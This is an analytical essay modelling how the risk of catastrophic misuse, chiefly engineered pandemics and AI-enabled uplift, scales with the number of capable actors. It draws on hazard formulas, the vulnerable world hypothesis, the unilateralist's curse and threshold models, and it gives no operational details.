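# How the risk of catastrophic misuse grows with the number of capable actors

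## What counts as a capable actor, an attempt and a success

Catastrophic misuse is the use of a technology to kill people or wreck societies on a vast scale. For most of the twentieth century, only a handful of states with nuclear arsenals or large biological weapons programmes could do this. Since around 2000, a number of scientists and philosophers have asked what happens as cheaper tools give small groups and individuals comparable destructive power. Their usual example is biotechnology, and in recent years they have added AI systems that could supply expertise a would-be attacker lacks. It seems obvious that the risk grows with the number of capable actors, but it is far less obvious by how much. If the number of people who could cause a catastrophe rises tenfold, the risk might also rise tenfold, but it might barely change or rise by much more.

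A capable actor is any person, group or state with the skills, money and access to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are 1,000 such actors, each with a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year (the attempt rate), and each attempt has a 20% chance of producing the intended harm (the success probability). Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.0002 expected catastrophes a year, or an average of one every 5,000 years. With 10,000 actors, the result is 0.002, or one every 500 years. The risk grows tenfold only because the example assumes that the attempt rate and success probability stay the same as the number of actors increases.

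### From a count of actors to a yearly probability

Real actors differ from one another, so the general formula is a sum. If actor i has attempt rate aᵢ and success probability sᵢ, the hazard H, meaning the expected number of catastrophes per year, is

H = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ

This formula is true by definition. People disagree about how the a's and s's change as n grows, that is, whether newcomers are as willing and as skilled as the first capable actors.

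H is a count, so it has no ceiling. A hazard of 2 means two expected catastrophes a year. The probability that a year brings at least one catastrophe does have a ceiling, namely 1. Each actor has a chance of 1 − aᵢsᵢ of causing nothing, and if the actors are independent, the chance that all of them cause nothing is the product of those terms, which for small risks comes very close to exp(−H). The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − exp(−H). While H is small the two measures are almost equal. Once H is large, most additional catastrophes fall in years that would have had one anyway, and the probability flattens out. With the rates of the opening example:

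| Capable actors | Hazard (expected per year) | Probability of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 1 million | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10 million | 2 | 86% |
| 100 million | 20 | over 99.99% |

*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) describes a world of 10 billion people in which 500 have a "doomsday button" and each has a 1% chance per decade of pushing it by mistake. The hazard is 5 expected pushes per decade, and the probability of doom is about 99%. With 50 buttons the probability would be 39%, and with 5,000 it would be almost 100%. Probability is the figure that matters for an event that ends civilisation, since that can happen only once. The loss of a city can happen repeatedly, so the hazard is the better guide there, because expected deaths keep rising with it even when the probability of at least one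 loss is already close to 100%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because copycats violate it and so does a crackdown after the first attack. A less obvious assumption concerns what the attempt rate means. A rate of one in a million could mean that every actor has a new one-in-a-million chance of acting each year, or that willingness is a fixed trait, so one person in a million would act at the first opportunity and the rest never would. The difference matters for actor-years, the number of actors multiplied by the years for which they hold the capability. A thousand actors over ten years and 10,000 actors over one year both make 10,000 actor-years. But if willingness is a fixed trait, the smaller group has about a 0.1% chance of containing anyone who would act, however long they hold the capability, while the larger group has a 1% chance.

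### Who belongs in the count

A capable actor has both skill and access. A microbiologist without a laboratory has only the skill, and a laboratory's night cleaner may have only the access. A tool that supplied what was missing would make either of them a capable actor without changing what they want. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) repeats an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. This figure measures only capability, not how many of those people would ever wish to do harm.

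It is open to argument whether actors should be counted as states or as individuals. Nine states are usually counted as having nuclear weapons, but Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the number of people inside a state who could launch them may be quite large. According to the former US war planner Daniel Ellsberg, Washington delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command for a good part of the Cold War, and more officers were physically able to launch than had the authority to. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. The right number is nine or several hundred, depending on whether the concern is a decision by a government or by an officer.

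A count of weapons or skills leaves out intent. Torres illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. World A has many kinds of world-destroying weapon, and nearly everyone has access to them, but its inhabitants are pacifists. World B has a single such weapon, available to a quarter of the population, and its inhabitants are psychopaths. World A is safer despite its huge n, because the formula multiplies n by the attempt rate, which is close to zero there.

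The hazard also depends on how success is defined. Bostrom sets the threshold for "civilizational devastation" at the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. If the threshold were a million deaths, more of the same attempts would count as successes.

Accidents have to be counted separately. Nobody attempts an accident, so an error rate replaces the attempt rate, and every user of the technology counts, including the great majority who would never hurt anyone. For this reason, Torres (2016) holds in *Agential Risks* that far more agents could cause a disaster by mistake than would cause one on purpose. It is also why making people kinder would remove the danger in world B but do little for safety in a world where the people holding the buttons make mistakes. Accidents and deliberate misuse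 can be hard to separate. A doomsday cult might release something by mistake while preparing to release it deliberately. Recklessness is also hard to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one research team that publishes an AI system with biological abilities because it alone thinks the benefits outweigh the dangers. If many teams could each take that step independently, the chance that at least one does so approaches 1 as their number grows, even if most of them think it unwise. Such a publication doesn't cause a catastrophe by itself, but it raises n.

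### Elasticity

The elasticity of risk with respect to the number of capable actors is the percentage rise in risk that goes with a 1% rise in that number. If the elasticity stays constant at e, a tenfold rise in actors multiplies the risk by 10 to the power e. The risk then rises by about a quarter if e is 0.1, roughly triples if e is 0.5, rises tenfold if e is 1, and rises about 32-fold if e is 1.5.

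Values below 1 arise when newcomers are less able or less willing than the actors already counted, or when the probability is already near its ceiling. In the table above, the elasticity of the yearly probability is practically 1 in the first row and about 0.3 at 10 million actors. Values above 1 require each actor to become more dangerous as the number of actors grows. Bostrom briefly mentions one way this could happen. After the first attack with a new weapon, everyone knows that such an act is possible, and people who would not otherwise have thought of it may get the idea. More actors would then mean an earlier first attack and a higher attempt rate after it.

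Hendrycks and colleagues make the boldest published claim about elasticity. They write that the chance of an engineered pandemic killing millions is "proportional to the number of people with the skills and access", and that AI assistants could give the skills to orders of magnitude more people and so raise the risk by orders of magnitude. This implies an elasticity of exactly 1, which they assert without deriving. It holds if the people an assistant brings in try and succeed as often as the existing 30,000. They may not. Novices may fail more often than trained scientists, even with an assistant's help, but they may also try more often, because years of study and supervision probably weed out some dangerous people from among trained scientists. Proportionality also requires a small hazard. At the rates in the opening example, 30,000 actors give a yearly probability of 0.6%, while a hundred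 times as many give 45%, a 75-fold rise.

Some years before their paper, the physician John Sotos built a model on the assumption that every capable actor adds the same independent risk.

### Where the worry came from

The astronomer Martin Rees did much to popularize the idea with his book *Our Final Century* (2003). In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) contrasted the hydrogen bomb, which is hard to build in secret, with biotechnology, which millions of people will one day be able to misuse as they can already misuse computers. He doubted that regulation could help much, because nobody could enforce it worldwide, just as nobody can enforce the drug laws worldwide. He did not expect extremists with definite political aims to use a pathogen, because its effects are too hard to predict. He feared a lone fanatic who thinks there are a few billion people too many and whose actions could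 have global reach.

Bostrom turned this fear into an argument. He imagines that in 1933, when Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. With such "easy nukes", he argues, cities would keep being destroyed until society could no longer put together a bomb. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material, which is very hard to make, but nothing guaranteed that difficulty, and the next invention may not have a similar one. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, no authority can reliably solve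 global problems, and human motives vary widely. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The case of easy nukes depends mostly on the last feature, the variety of motives. For almost any act, however destructive or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. Among 8 billion people that would be over 8,000. He cites no survey or count of cases for the figure. Converting it from a share of people to a yearly attempt rate also requires an assumption about how soon they would act.

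The number of successful attempts needed to cause a catastrophe depends on how much harm each one can do. A bomb that five semi-skilled people could build in a year would threaten some cities but perhaps leave most standing. If five such people could instead make, in the same time, a biological agent that could kill billions from one release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would last only a few years.

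Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the danger by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be, so devastation might take thousands of willing users or only one. He treats each order of magnitude for the number of users needed as about equally likely. Halving the residual changes the outcome only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old. A factor of two is 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the possibilities span three to six orders of magnitude, halving matters in between 10% and 5% of cases. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe argue that only the near-complete removal of the residual would help, because in many of these scenarios a lone individual could cause the devastation.

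These figures imply an elasticity of roughly 0.07 to 0.15. If it held for increases as well, a tenfold rise in the number of willing people would raise the risk by only 20% to 40%. This is compatible with the proportional claim of Hendrycks and colleagues because the starting points differ. They begin with a few tens of thousands of specialists and a low hazard, so each additional person raises the risk noticeably. The figures here assume a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people, and in most versions of that world enough willing people already exist. The low elasticity is therefore not reassuring, since it reflects a risk that is already close to its ceiling. It is also an average over our uncertainty about how many willing people are required. For any single technology in this argument, the whole increase in risk comes when the number of willing people reaches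 the number required.

Torres asked who might be in the residual. *Agential Risks* considers who would push a button, within everyone's reach, that would destroy the world. Anyone who pushed it to cause extinction would have to want both their own death and everybody else's. That rules out nearly all states and most political terrorists, who need the world to exist so that they can rule or reform it. Torres's fuller 2018 classification sorts the remainder by motive into apocalyptic terrorists, who believe that destroying the world will save it; radical ecoterrorists; misguided moral actors, such as those negative utilitarians who conclude that ending all life is the surest way to end suffering; and idiosyncratic actors with private grievances, like school shooters. The list ends with machine superintelligence and hostile extraterrestrials. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*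 (Torres 2023) added a second classification, by aim: killing much of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off a global war, or causing extinction. This one is more useful for calculating risk, because an attempt can only be judged a success or failure against its aim. Neither classification provides a number, and knowing that such people exist barely reduces the uncertainty about the attempt rate. Kallenborn and Ackerman have since looked for violent groups that have both the means and the motive.

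### What the record can measure

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage over time, whether with guns, germs, planes or computers. His complaint is fair, and it is hard to answer because no small group has demonstrably caused a catastrophe of the size at issue.

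If no catastrophe occurs in a given number of actor-years, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 3 divided by that number. Suppose 1,000 capable actors have existed for 50 years without causing a catastrophe. The limit is then 3 in 50,000, or 0.00006 per actor-year, which is 300 times the rate in the opening example. The record is consistent with both rates, but 10,000 actors would cause a catastrophe every 500 years at the example's rate and about every 20 months at the limit.

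Even after a catastrophe, it may be unclear whether the event should be counted. In 2017 Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that, before 2021 began, the world would see the start of a disaster caused by "bioterror or bioerror" (error meaning an accident) that produced a million casualties in six months. Covid-19 then killed 1.8 million people in 2020 alone. The Star's opinion piece *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) treated the bet as already won, but in December 2024 the science writer Ridley (2024) reported that nobody yet knew who would win. Whether the deaths counted depended on where the virus came from.

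Researchers therefore study the factors separately, and each body of evidence covers only some of them. Records of terrorism contain real attempts, mostly by people whose weapons could never have killed a million. Laboratory accident reports give error rates for trained staff in regulated buildings, but include very few outbreaks. The history of state weapons programmes covers actors with ample means, nearly all of whom held back. Trials of AI assistance measure what novices can do, but the volunteers have no wish to harm anyone. Records of cyberattacks come closest to covering the number of actors, their attempts and their successes together, but for harms far short of catastrophe. Anyone estimating the product of all the factors has to multiply an attempt rate from one population by a success probability from another, and assume that both apply to a third.

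## Models in which every capable actor adds the same independent risk

The simplest model of misuse gives every capable actor the same yearly probability, P, of causing a catastrophe and assumes that no actor's choice affects anyone else's. Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used it to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can destroy it. The model's two inputs are the number of capable actors, E, and P, which is the attempt rate multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds.

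Multiplying the actors' separate chances of causing nothing, 1 − P each, over all E actors and y years gives the probability of survival:

S(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

For a given P, survival depends only on the number of actor-years, which is the exponent. When P is small, S(y) is approximately exp(−EPy), where EP is the hazard. Survival falls to one half when EPy reaches ln 2, so the median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years. The mean is slightly below 1/(EP), which Sotos gives as the upper limit on a civilisation's expected lifetime.

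If 10,000 actors each have a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing a disaster (P = 10^-7), the hazard is 0.001 a year. The chance of disaster reaches 1% after about 10 years, 10% after 105 years and 50% after about 700. A million actors with a one-in-a-billion chance each (P = 10^-9) produce the same hazard and the same median time to disaster, because there are a hundred times as many actors and each is a hundred times safer. If the number of actors, E, rises tenfold while P stays the same, the median drops from about 700 years to 70. The elasticity of the hazard with respect to E is exactly 1, so a growing profession stays as safe as it is today only if P falls as fast as E rises.

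Sotos estimated E by counting authors in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, as a stand-in for people able to misuse biotechnology. Even with values of P that he considered optimistic, the median came out at decades to centuries. Authorship is a poor measure of capability. A paper's authors may include a statistician who has never handled a sample, while technicians and company scientists with practical skill may never publish. Writing a competent genetics paper also requires far less ability than ending a civilisation would. Since the median is inversely proportional to E, counting ten times too many people makes the median ten times too short.

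There is even less evidence for the value of P, and years without a catastrophe add little. Twenty such years at constant E would establish with 95% confidence only that the median time to a catastrophe is above 4.6 years. A better count of scientists would not tighten that limit, because the record constrains only the product of E and P.

Sotos built the model to address the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the assumption that Earth is nothing special and the lack of any sign of alien civilisations. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, the mathematician Cooper (2013) had already argued that every species that reaches the space age will almost immediately use the computers that let it build rockets to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. In the formula, this means EP becomes so large that the median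 is short compared with the time a species needs to spread among the stars. Sotos calculated that, because the number of surviving civilisations halves with every median that passes, only one in 2^80, or about 10^24, is left after 80 medians. He considers this severe enough to serve as the "Great Filter", Hanson's name for whatever keeps nearly all matter in the universe from becoming a visible civilisation.

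### When the number of actors grows

Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, an unfinished draft, object that a technological civilisation does not keep E constant. Its tools get cheaper, and more people can buy them. The formula is easy to adapt. Instead of multiplying E by the number of years, one adds up the actor-years as they accumulate:

S(T) = exp(−P ∫₀ᵀ E(t) dt)

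Growth in the number of actors greatly shortens the median time to disaster. For the 10,000 actors with P = 10^-7, the median was about 700 years. If their number doubles every ten years, the median is 56 years, and if it doubles every two years, it is 16. The starting number matters less than it does without growth. With 100,000 actors at the start and a doubling every ten years, the median is 25 years. Starting with ten times as many actors therefore brings the median forward by about three decades, which is roughly how long the smaller group would take to grow tenfold.

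The example in the draft starts with one actor and a P of one in 100,000, and lets the number of actors grow as e^(0.5t). Shovelain and Turchin calculate the probability of catastrophe by time t as

1 − 0.99999^(t·e^(0.5t))

This puts the median at about 17 years, but the formula needs two corrections. In a comment left in the draft, someone asks why the number of actors at time t can't go into the formula for a constant number. That would treat everyone who is capable in year t as having been capable since year 0. The correct total is the integral of e^(0.5t) from 0 to T, which is 2(e^(0.5T) − 1), and it moves the median to 21 years. The second correction is to the growth rate. Shovelain and Turchin want the number of actors to double every two years, by analogy with Moore's law for computer chips, but e^(0.5t) doubles every 1.4 years. With both corrections, the median is 29 years.

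Their main conclusion is that the risk goes from negligible to overwhelming within a single "dangerous decade", which could start as early as the 2020s. This holds only in a weaker form, because the length of the transition depends on how fast the number of actors grows. Under steady exponential growth from a low starting risk, the accumulated probability takes about 8.8 doublings to go from 1% to 99%, whatever the values of P and the starting number. That is 18 years if the number of actors doubles every two years, and 88 years if it doubles every ten. The same arithmetic supports their observation that the result is not very sensitive to P, since making P ten times smaller delays the whole curve by only 3.3 doublings.

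The risk builds up far more slowly when the number of actors is constant, and more slowly than Shovelain and Turchin's comparison table suggests. In the table, the risk for 100 actors and the same P reaches 95% after 200 years. Under the formula, it is 18% after 200 years and takes 3,000 years to reach 95%. Shovelain and Turchin correctly use the 3,000-year figure elsewhere in the draft.

Shovelain and Turchin derive the exponential growth in the number of actors from falling prices. Large fortunes roughly follow a power law (a Pareto distribution), for which they cite an exponent of 1.59 in the United States. With that exponent, halving the price of equipment multiplies the number of people who can afford it by 2^1.59, or about three. If the price halves every two years, the number of potential buyers doubles every 1.3 years, which is close to the rate in their formula. The derivation treats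 money as the only barrier, although a buyer also needs skill. Such growth also can't last, because 10,000 actors doubling every two years would outnumber humanity after about 39 years. From then on, E would be nearly constant and the hazard would stop climbing.

In another version of the model, P also rises, because the technology itself becomes more dangerous. The accumulated risk then goes from 2% to near certainty in less than ten months. This result deserves little weight, because the speed comes from the function chosen for P, an exponential of an exponential, and not from data about any technology. Shortly before the end of the third year, the function gives each actor a yearly probability above 1, which is impossible. The draft includes a note about the need for a cap.

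They also point out that smaller catastrophes are likely to come before larger ones, and that one of them might halt technological progress before the largest become possible. Their equations leave this out. If it happened, the actors would not be independent over time, because an early disaster would change what later actors can do. This protection fails if the number of actors grows so fast that many smaller disasters strike together and add up to a global one.

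### When actors differ

Real people do not all have the same P. Sotos says that a spread in P lowers the chance of survival, which is true if the differences are fixed and known and the average stays the same. Two actors who each have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe leave a 25% chance of survival. If one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, survival drops to 9%, because ln(1 − P) curves downwards and the extra danger from the riskier actor outweighs the extra safety from the other. For small probabilities the effect is negligible. Among a million actors who average one in a million, doubling the risk of half of them and removing it from the other half lowers the chance of surviving a year by less than one part in a million.

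The direction reverses when the differences between actors are lasting and nobody knows which actor has which P. A million actors over ten years can be modeled in two ways. In the first, each actor has an independent one-in-a-million chance of acting every year, so the probability of survival over ten million actor-years is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. In the second, each actor has a one-in-a-million chance of being someone who is certain to act at once, and everybody else is harmless for life. The group then avoids disaster if it contains no such person, which has a probability of e^(−1), or about 37%. The two models give the same survival probability after one year but differ by a factor of about 8,000 after ten.

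| Who is dangerous | 1 million actors, 1 year | 1 million actors, 10 years | 10 million actors, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with a one-in-a-million chance each year | 37% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| One person in 100,000, with a 10% chance each year | 37% | 0.15% | 0.005% |
| One person in a million, certain to act at once | 37% | 37% | 0.005% |

*Probability that no catastrophe occurs.*

In the bottom row, willingness is a fixed trait, so a group that causes no catastrophe in the first year will cause none later unless new people join. Risk therefore depends on how many people ever have the capability, not on actor-years, and time adds risk only through turnover, which every profession has. If 5% of the million leave each year and newcomers replace them, about 1.5 million people will have held the capability after ten years, and the chance of survival drops from 37% to 22%.

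The value of a safety measure depends on which row is nearest the truth. If dangerousness is a lasting trait, checking people once, before they gain access, removes most of the risk, and a technology that the same people have held for decades deserves some trust. If anyone might become dangerous in any year, through illness, debt or a grievance, a single check soon goes out of date. Most people probably fall somewhere between, as in the middle row.

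Uncertainty about P has a similar effect even if everyone is identical. Suppose 10,000 actors all share one value of P, which is equally likely to be 10^-8, 10^-7 or 10^-6. Putting the average of these values into the formula gives a 7.5% chance of surviving 700 years. Calculating survival for each value and then averaging the results gives 48%, because a civilisation with the low value is very likely to survive, which raises the average more than the near-certain loss at the high value lowers it.

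This uncertainty about P also lowers the elasticity. Over one decade, the same three values imply a 3.5% chance of disaster. Ten times as many actors would raise that to 25%, a sevenfold increase. If P had a single known value and the risk also started at 3.5%, it would rise to 30%. The increase is smaller under uncertainty because, where P is high, the risk is already closer to its limit of 100% and each extra actor adds less.

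This problem especially affects the argument about alien civilisations. The figure of one survivor in 10^24 assumes that every civilisation faces the same constant hazard for 80 median survival times. If one in a thousand reduced P to nearly zero, roughly one in a thousand would survive, and something else would have to explain why we see no alien civilisations.

### Well-meaning actors who misjudge

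So far, P could reflect malice, madness or plain error. In the model in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), P is positive even though every actor wants the best for everyone. Each of N actors can take some step alone, such as releasing a discovery or cooling the planet with aerosols, and will take it if they believe it does more good than harm. The step's true value, V*, is negative, but nobody knows it, so each actor relies on an estimate equal to V* plus a random error.

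An actor wrongly goes ahead when the error is large enough to make a harmful step look beneficial, that is, when it exceeds −V*. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, each actor goes ahead with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N

This is Sotos's formula for a single year, with misjudgement as the source of the risk. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and V* is −1, the probability that at least one actor goes ahead is 16% with one actor, 29% with two and 58% with five. (Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% with four actors, but their formula gives 49.9%.) When each actor can act alone, the most optimistic one determines whether the step is taken. A majority vote would usually prevent it, because most of the actors correctly think it harmful.

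Their historical examples include the publication of the hydrogen bomb's mechanism. Until the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known it, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it, believing that secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. Whether they were wrong is debatable, but the case of Thomas Austin is clearer. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants devastated large areas of farmland.

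The more harmful a step is, the more actors it takes before one of them is likely to take it by mistake. A single actor would mistake a step with V* = −3 for a good one only 0.13% of the time, though this figure depends on very large errors being as rare as they are under a normal distribution. In their earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the probability of a mistaken step climbs towards 1 as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the step is worse than that limit. In that case, no actor ever makes a big enough mistake. General optimism raises the risk, possibly enough that even a lone actor is likely to go ahead. General caution lowers it, but the risk still grows with N as long as some actor could err badly enough.

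Independence is the weak point here too, because people who weigh up the same step tend to read the same papers and share the same blind spots. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, worked out what happens when judgements are correlated. They had panels of AI models in mind, but their mathematics applies to any group in which one approval is enough. Each error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is private, and the correlation ρ is the shared part's portion of the variance. As ρ rises, the chance that at least one member approves falls. As ρ approaches 1, it falls to the chance for a single member, since everyone now makes the same mistakes. But for any ρ below 1 it still approaches certainty as the group grows. With half of the variance shared, their formula gives these probabilities of a mistaken step:

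| Actors | V* = −1, independent | V* = −1, ρ = 0.5 | V* = −3, independent | V* = −3, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 84% | 13% | 5.6% |

For the very harmful step, going from 10 to 100 actors multiplies the risk by more than nine if judgements are independent and by about five if they are half shared. Sharing lowers the elasticity from nearly 1 to about 0.7, even though the risk is still far below its ceiling. The cause is the same as with the unknown P. When the shared error is small, nearly everyone holds back, and when it is large, several actors would go ahead although one would be enough.

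AI advice could raise the correlation. Li and Hai measured average error correlations of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Repeated runs of one model made nearly identical errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions.

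The hiring simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) has the same structure as the curse, since an applicant needs only one firm's yes to get an interview. Twenty firms each pick an AI model at random to rank the applicants, and each interviews the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, 99.7% of applicants would get at least one interview, but with real models only about 80% did.

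Actors who consult the same AI should not be counted as one actor, because people add their own errors to whatever an adviser tells them. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten agents running the same model have the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. That figure measures the accuracy of a pooled forecast, whereas the unilateralist's curse depends on the single most optimistic judgement. A shared adviser that wrongly approved of a step would also mislead everyone at once.

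Actors who know about the danger can reduce it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each actor should estimate the step's value on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it. In their example, where the true value is as likely to be positive as negative and varies as much as the errors do, a lone actor should go ahead whenever the estimate is above 0. The threshold should rise to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four. For a step whose true value is −1, this cuts the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead from 50% to 9%. Actors can also defer to a vote or to an existing institution, which requires no calculation. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The halt lasted until the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Where actors behave like this, P falls as their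 number rises, and the risk grows less than proportionally. But the remedy requires goodwill and a rough idea of how many others could act, and a person who wants the catastrophe has no reason to set a higher threshold.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it often matters in practice, because institutions already restrain lone actors without requiring anyone to reason well. He notes that many cities could afford to start cooling the planet, but one seems very unlikely to do so if the rest of the world objects. A chemist can safely advance a promising drug candidate that may have side effects, because later tests are meant to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, in badly regulated fields and with new technologies, where society has not yet built such checks. Catastrophic misuse of a new technology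 can meet all three conditions.

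## Models in which risk jumps when a threshold is crossed

In a threshold model, a small change in one quantity can have a much larger effect on risk. One such quantity is the skill or money that a catastrophic act requires. When that requirement falls, more people become capable. Another is the number of incidents that a society can handle at once. A simpler model takes the number of actors as given and treats every incident alike. If each capable actor adds the same independent risk, ten times as many actors bring ten times the hazard, so the elasticity of hazard with respect to the number of actors is 1. A lower requirement tends to bring in weaker actors, which pushes the elasticity below 1, while a limited capacity to respond can push it well above 1.

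### How many people a lower requirement admits

Suppose a catastrophic act requires a certain level of skill, and skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) among 8 billion people. If the required level is z standard deviations above the average, 8 billion × (1 − Φ(z)) people meet it, where Φ(z) is the share of people below that level.

| Requirement, in standard deviations above average | People who meet it | Increase over the row above |
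|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | |
| 5 | 2,300 | 290-fold |
| 4 | 250,000 | 110-fold |
| 3 | 11 million | 43-fold |
| 2 | 180 million | 17-fold |

Although each person either meets the skill requirement or does not, the number of capable people rises smoothly as long as the requirement falls smoothly. It jumps only if the requirement drops suddenly, for example because someone publishes a tool that does what only a rare expert could do before. If skill were normally distributed and the tool lowered the requirement from 5 standard deviations above the mean to 4, the number of capable people would rise 110-fold on the day of publication.

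The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an early, half-joking version of this idea. In his "Moore's Law for Mad Science", as described in Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, or one standard deviation (15 points) every 22.5 years. If the minimum started at 175, the number of capable people would grow from 2,300 to 250,000 in the first 22.5 years, doubling every 3.3 years on average, and to 11 million in the next 22.5 years, doubling every 4.2 years on average. Growth would be fast but gradually slow, with no jump. The starting figures are uncertain because no test measures an IQ of 175 reliably and nobody knows whether the bell curve holds that far out. Patience and manual skill may also matter more than IQ.

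The philosopher Toby Ord has said that the spread of biotechnology could make the pool of people that might include someone bent on mass murder "thousands or millions of times larger". *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023), a critical essay, opens with this remark. On the bell curve, a thousandfold increase from 2,300 people requires the threshold to fall by 1.6 standard deviations, which would take 35 years at Yudkowsky's pace. A millionfold increase requires a fall of 4.4 standard deviations, which would make more than a quarter of humanity capable.

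Under the power law of wealth that Shovelain and Turchin assumed, the number of people who can pay for the act triples whenever its cost halves. Making the act ten times cheaper multiplies that number by 39, and making it a hundred times cheaper multiplies it by about 1,500. These factors are the same at every starting price, whereas on the bell curve each further step down brings a smaller proportional increase. They can't hold down to the lowest prices, however. An abstract reproduced in *Power laws*, a set of online notes, describes the power law as a first approximation for top incomes, and most people earn far less.

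An actor needs both skill and money. If 250,000 people have the skill, and one person in 1,000 has the money regardless of skill, 250 people have both. Halving the cost raises the number with both to about 750, and lowering the skill requirement by one standard deviation raises it to about 11,000. The calculation leaves out groups, in which a rich member can pay a skilled one.

None of this changes the elasticity unless newcomers are less dangerous than the actors already counted. They may well be, because an actor who barely meets a requirement will probably fail more often than one who far exceeds it.

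### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) model whether many weak actors or a few strong ones pose the greater biological risk. Actors differ in power, which roughly means their resources and ability. Power is distributed according to a power law, so strong actors are rare. To get from intent to harm, an actor must complete all N steps of a risk chain. The probability of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for very weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near 1.

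Because the steps are independent, an actor who passes each one with probability s completes all N with probability s^N. Suppose there are a million weak actors with power 1, 10,000 middling actors with power 10 and 100 strong actors with power 100, so that actors become a hundred times rarer with each tenfold rise in power. Suppose also that an actor with power x passes a step with probability x/(x + 10), which gives an S-shaped curve when power is plotted on a logarithmic scale. A weak actor then passes a step 9% of the time, a middling one 50% and a strong one 91%. If every actor tried the chain once, the expected numbers of successes would be as follows.

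| Steps | Successes by weak actors | By middling actors | By strong actors | Rise in total if weak actors become ten times as numerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,909 | 5,000 | 91 | 9.5-fold |
| 2 | 8,264 | 2,500 | 83 | 7.9-fold |
| 3 | 751 | 1,250 | 75 | 4.3-fold |
| 4 | 68 | 625 | 68 | 1.8-fold |
| 6 | 0.6 | 156 | 56 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.00004 | 10 | 39 | under 0.001% |

With one step in the chain, weak actors account for 95% of the successes. With ten steps, a weak actor's chance of completing the chain is about one in 26 billion, and the 100 strong actors account for 80% of the successes. A strong actor is ten times as likely as a weak one to pass each step, so it is 10^N times as likely to complete a chain of N steps. There are 10^4 weak actors for every strong one, so the two groups are expected to produce the same number of successes when the chain has four steps.

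Once an actor can pass nearly every step, more power barely improves its chance of success, but actors with more power are still rarer. The most likely perpetrator is therefore strong enough to have a fair chance at each step, but not much stronger. If power varied continuously in this example, the tenfold band of power that contributes most to the risk would centre on 5(N − 2), where N is the number of steps. This gives 40 for ten steps and 5 for three. For two steps or fewer, the formula gives zero or less, so the weakest actors contribute most.

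Sandberg and Nelson reach the same two conclusions in general form. If an event occurs, a very powerful actor probably caused it, even though there are far fewer such actors than weaker ones. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely cause.

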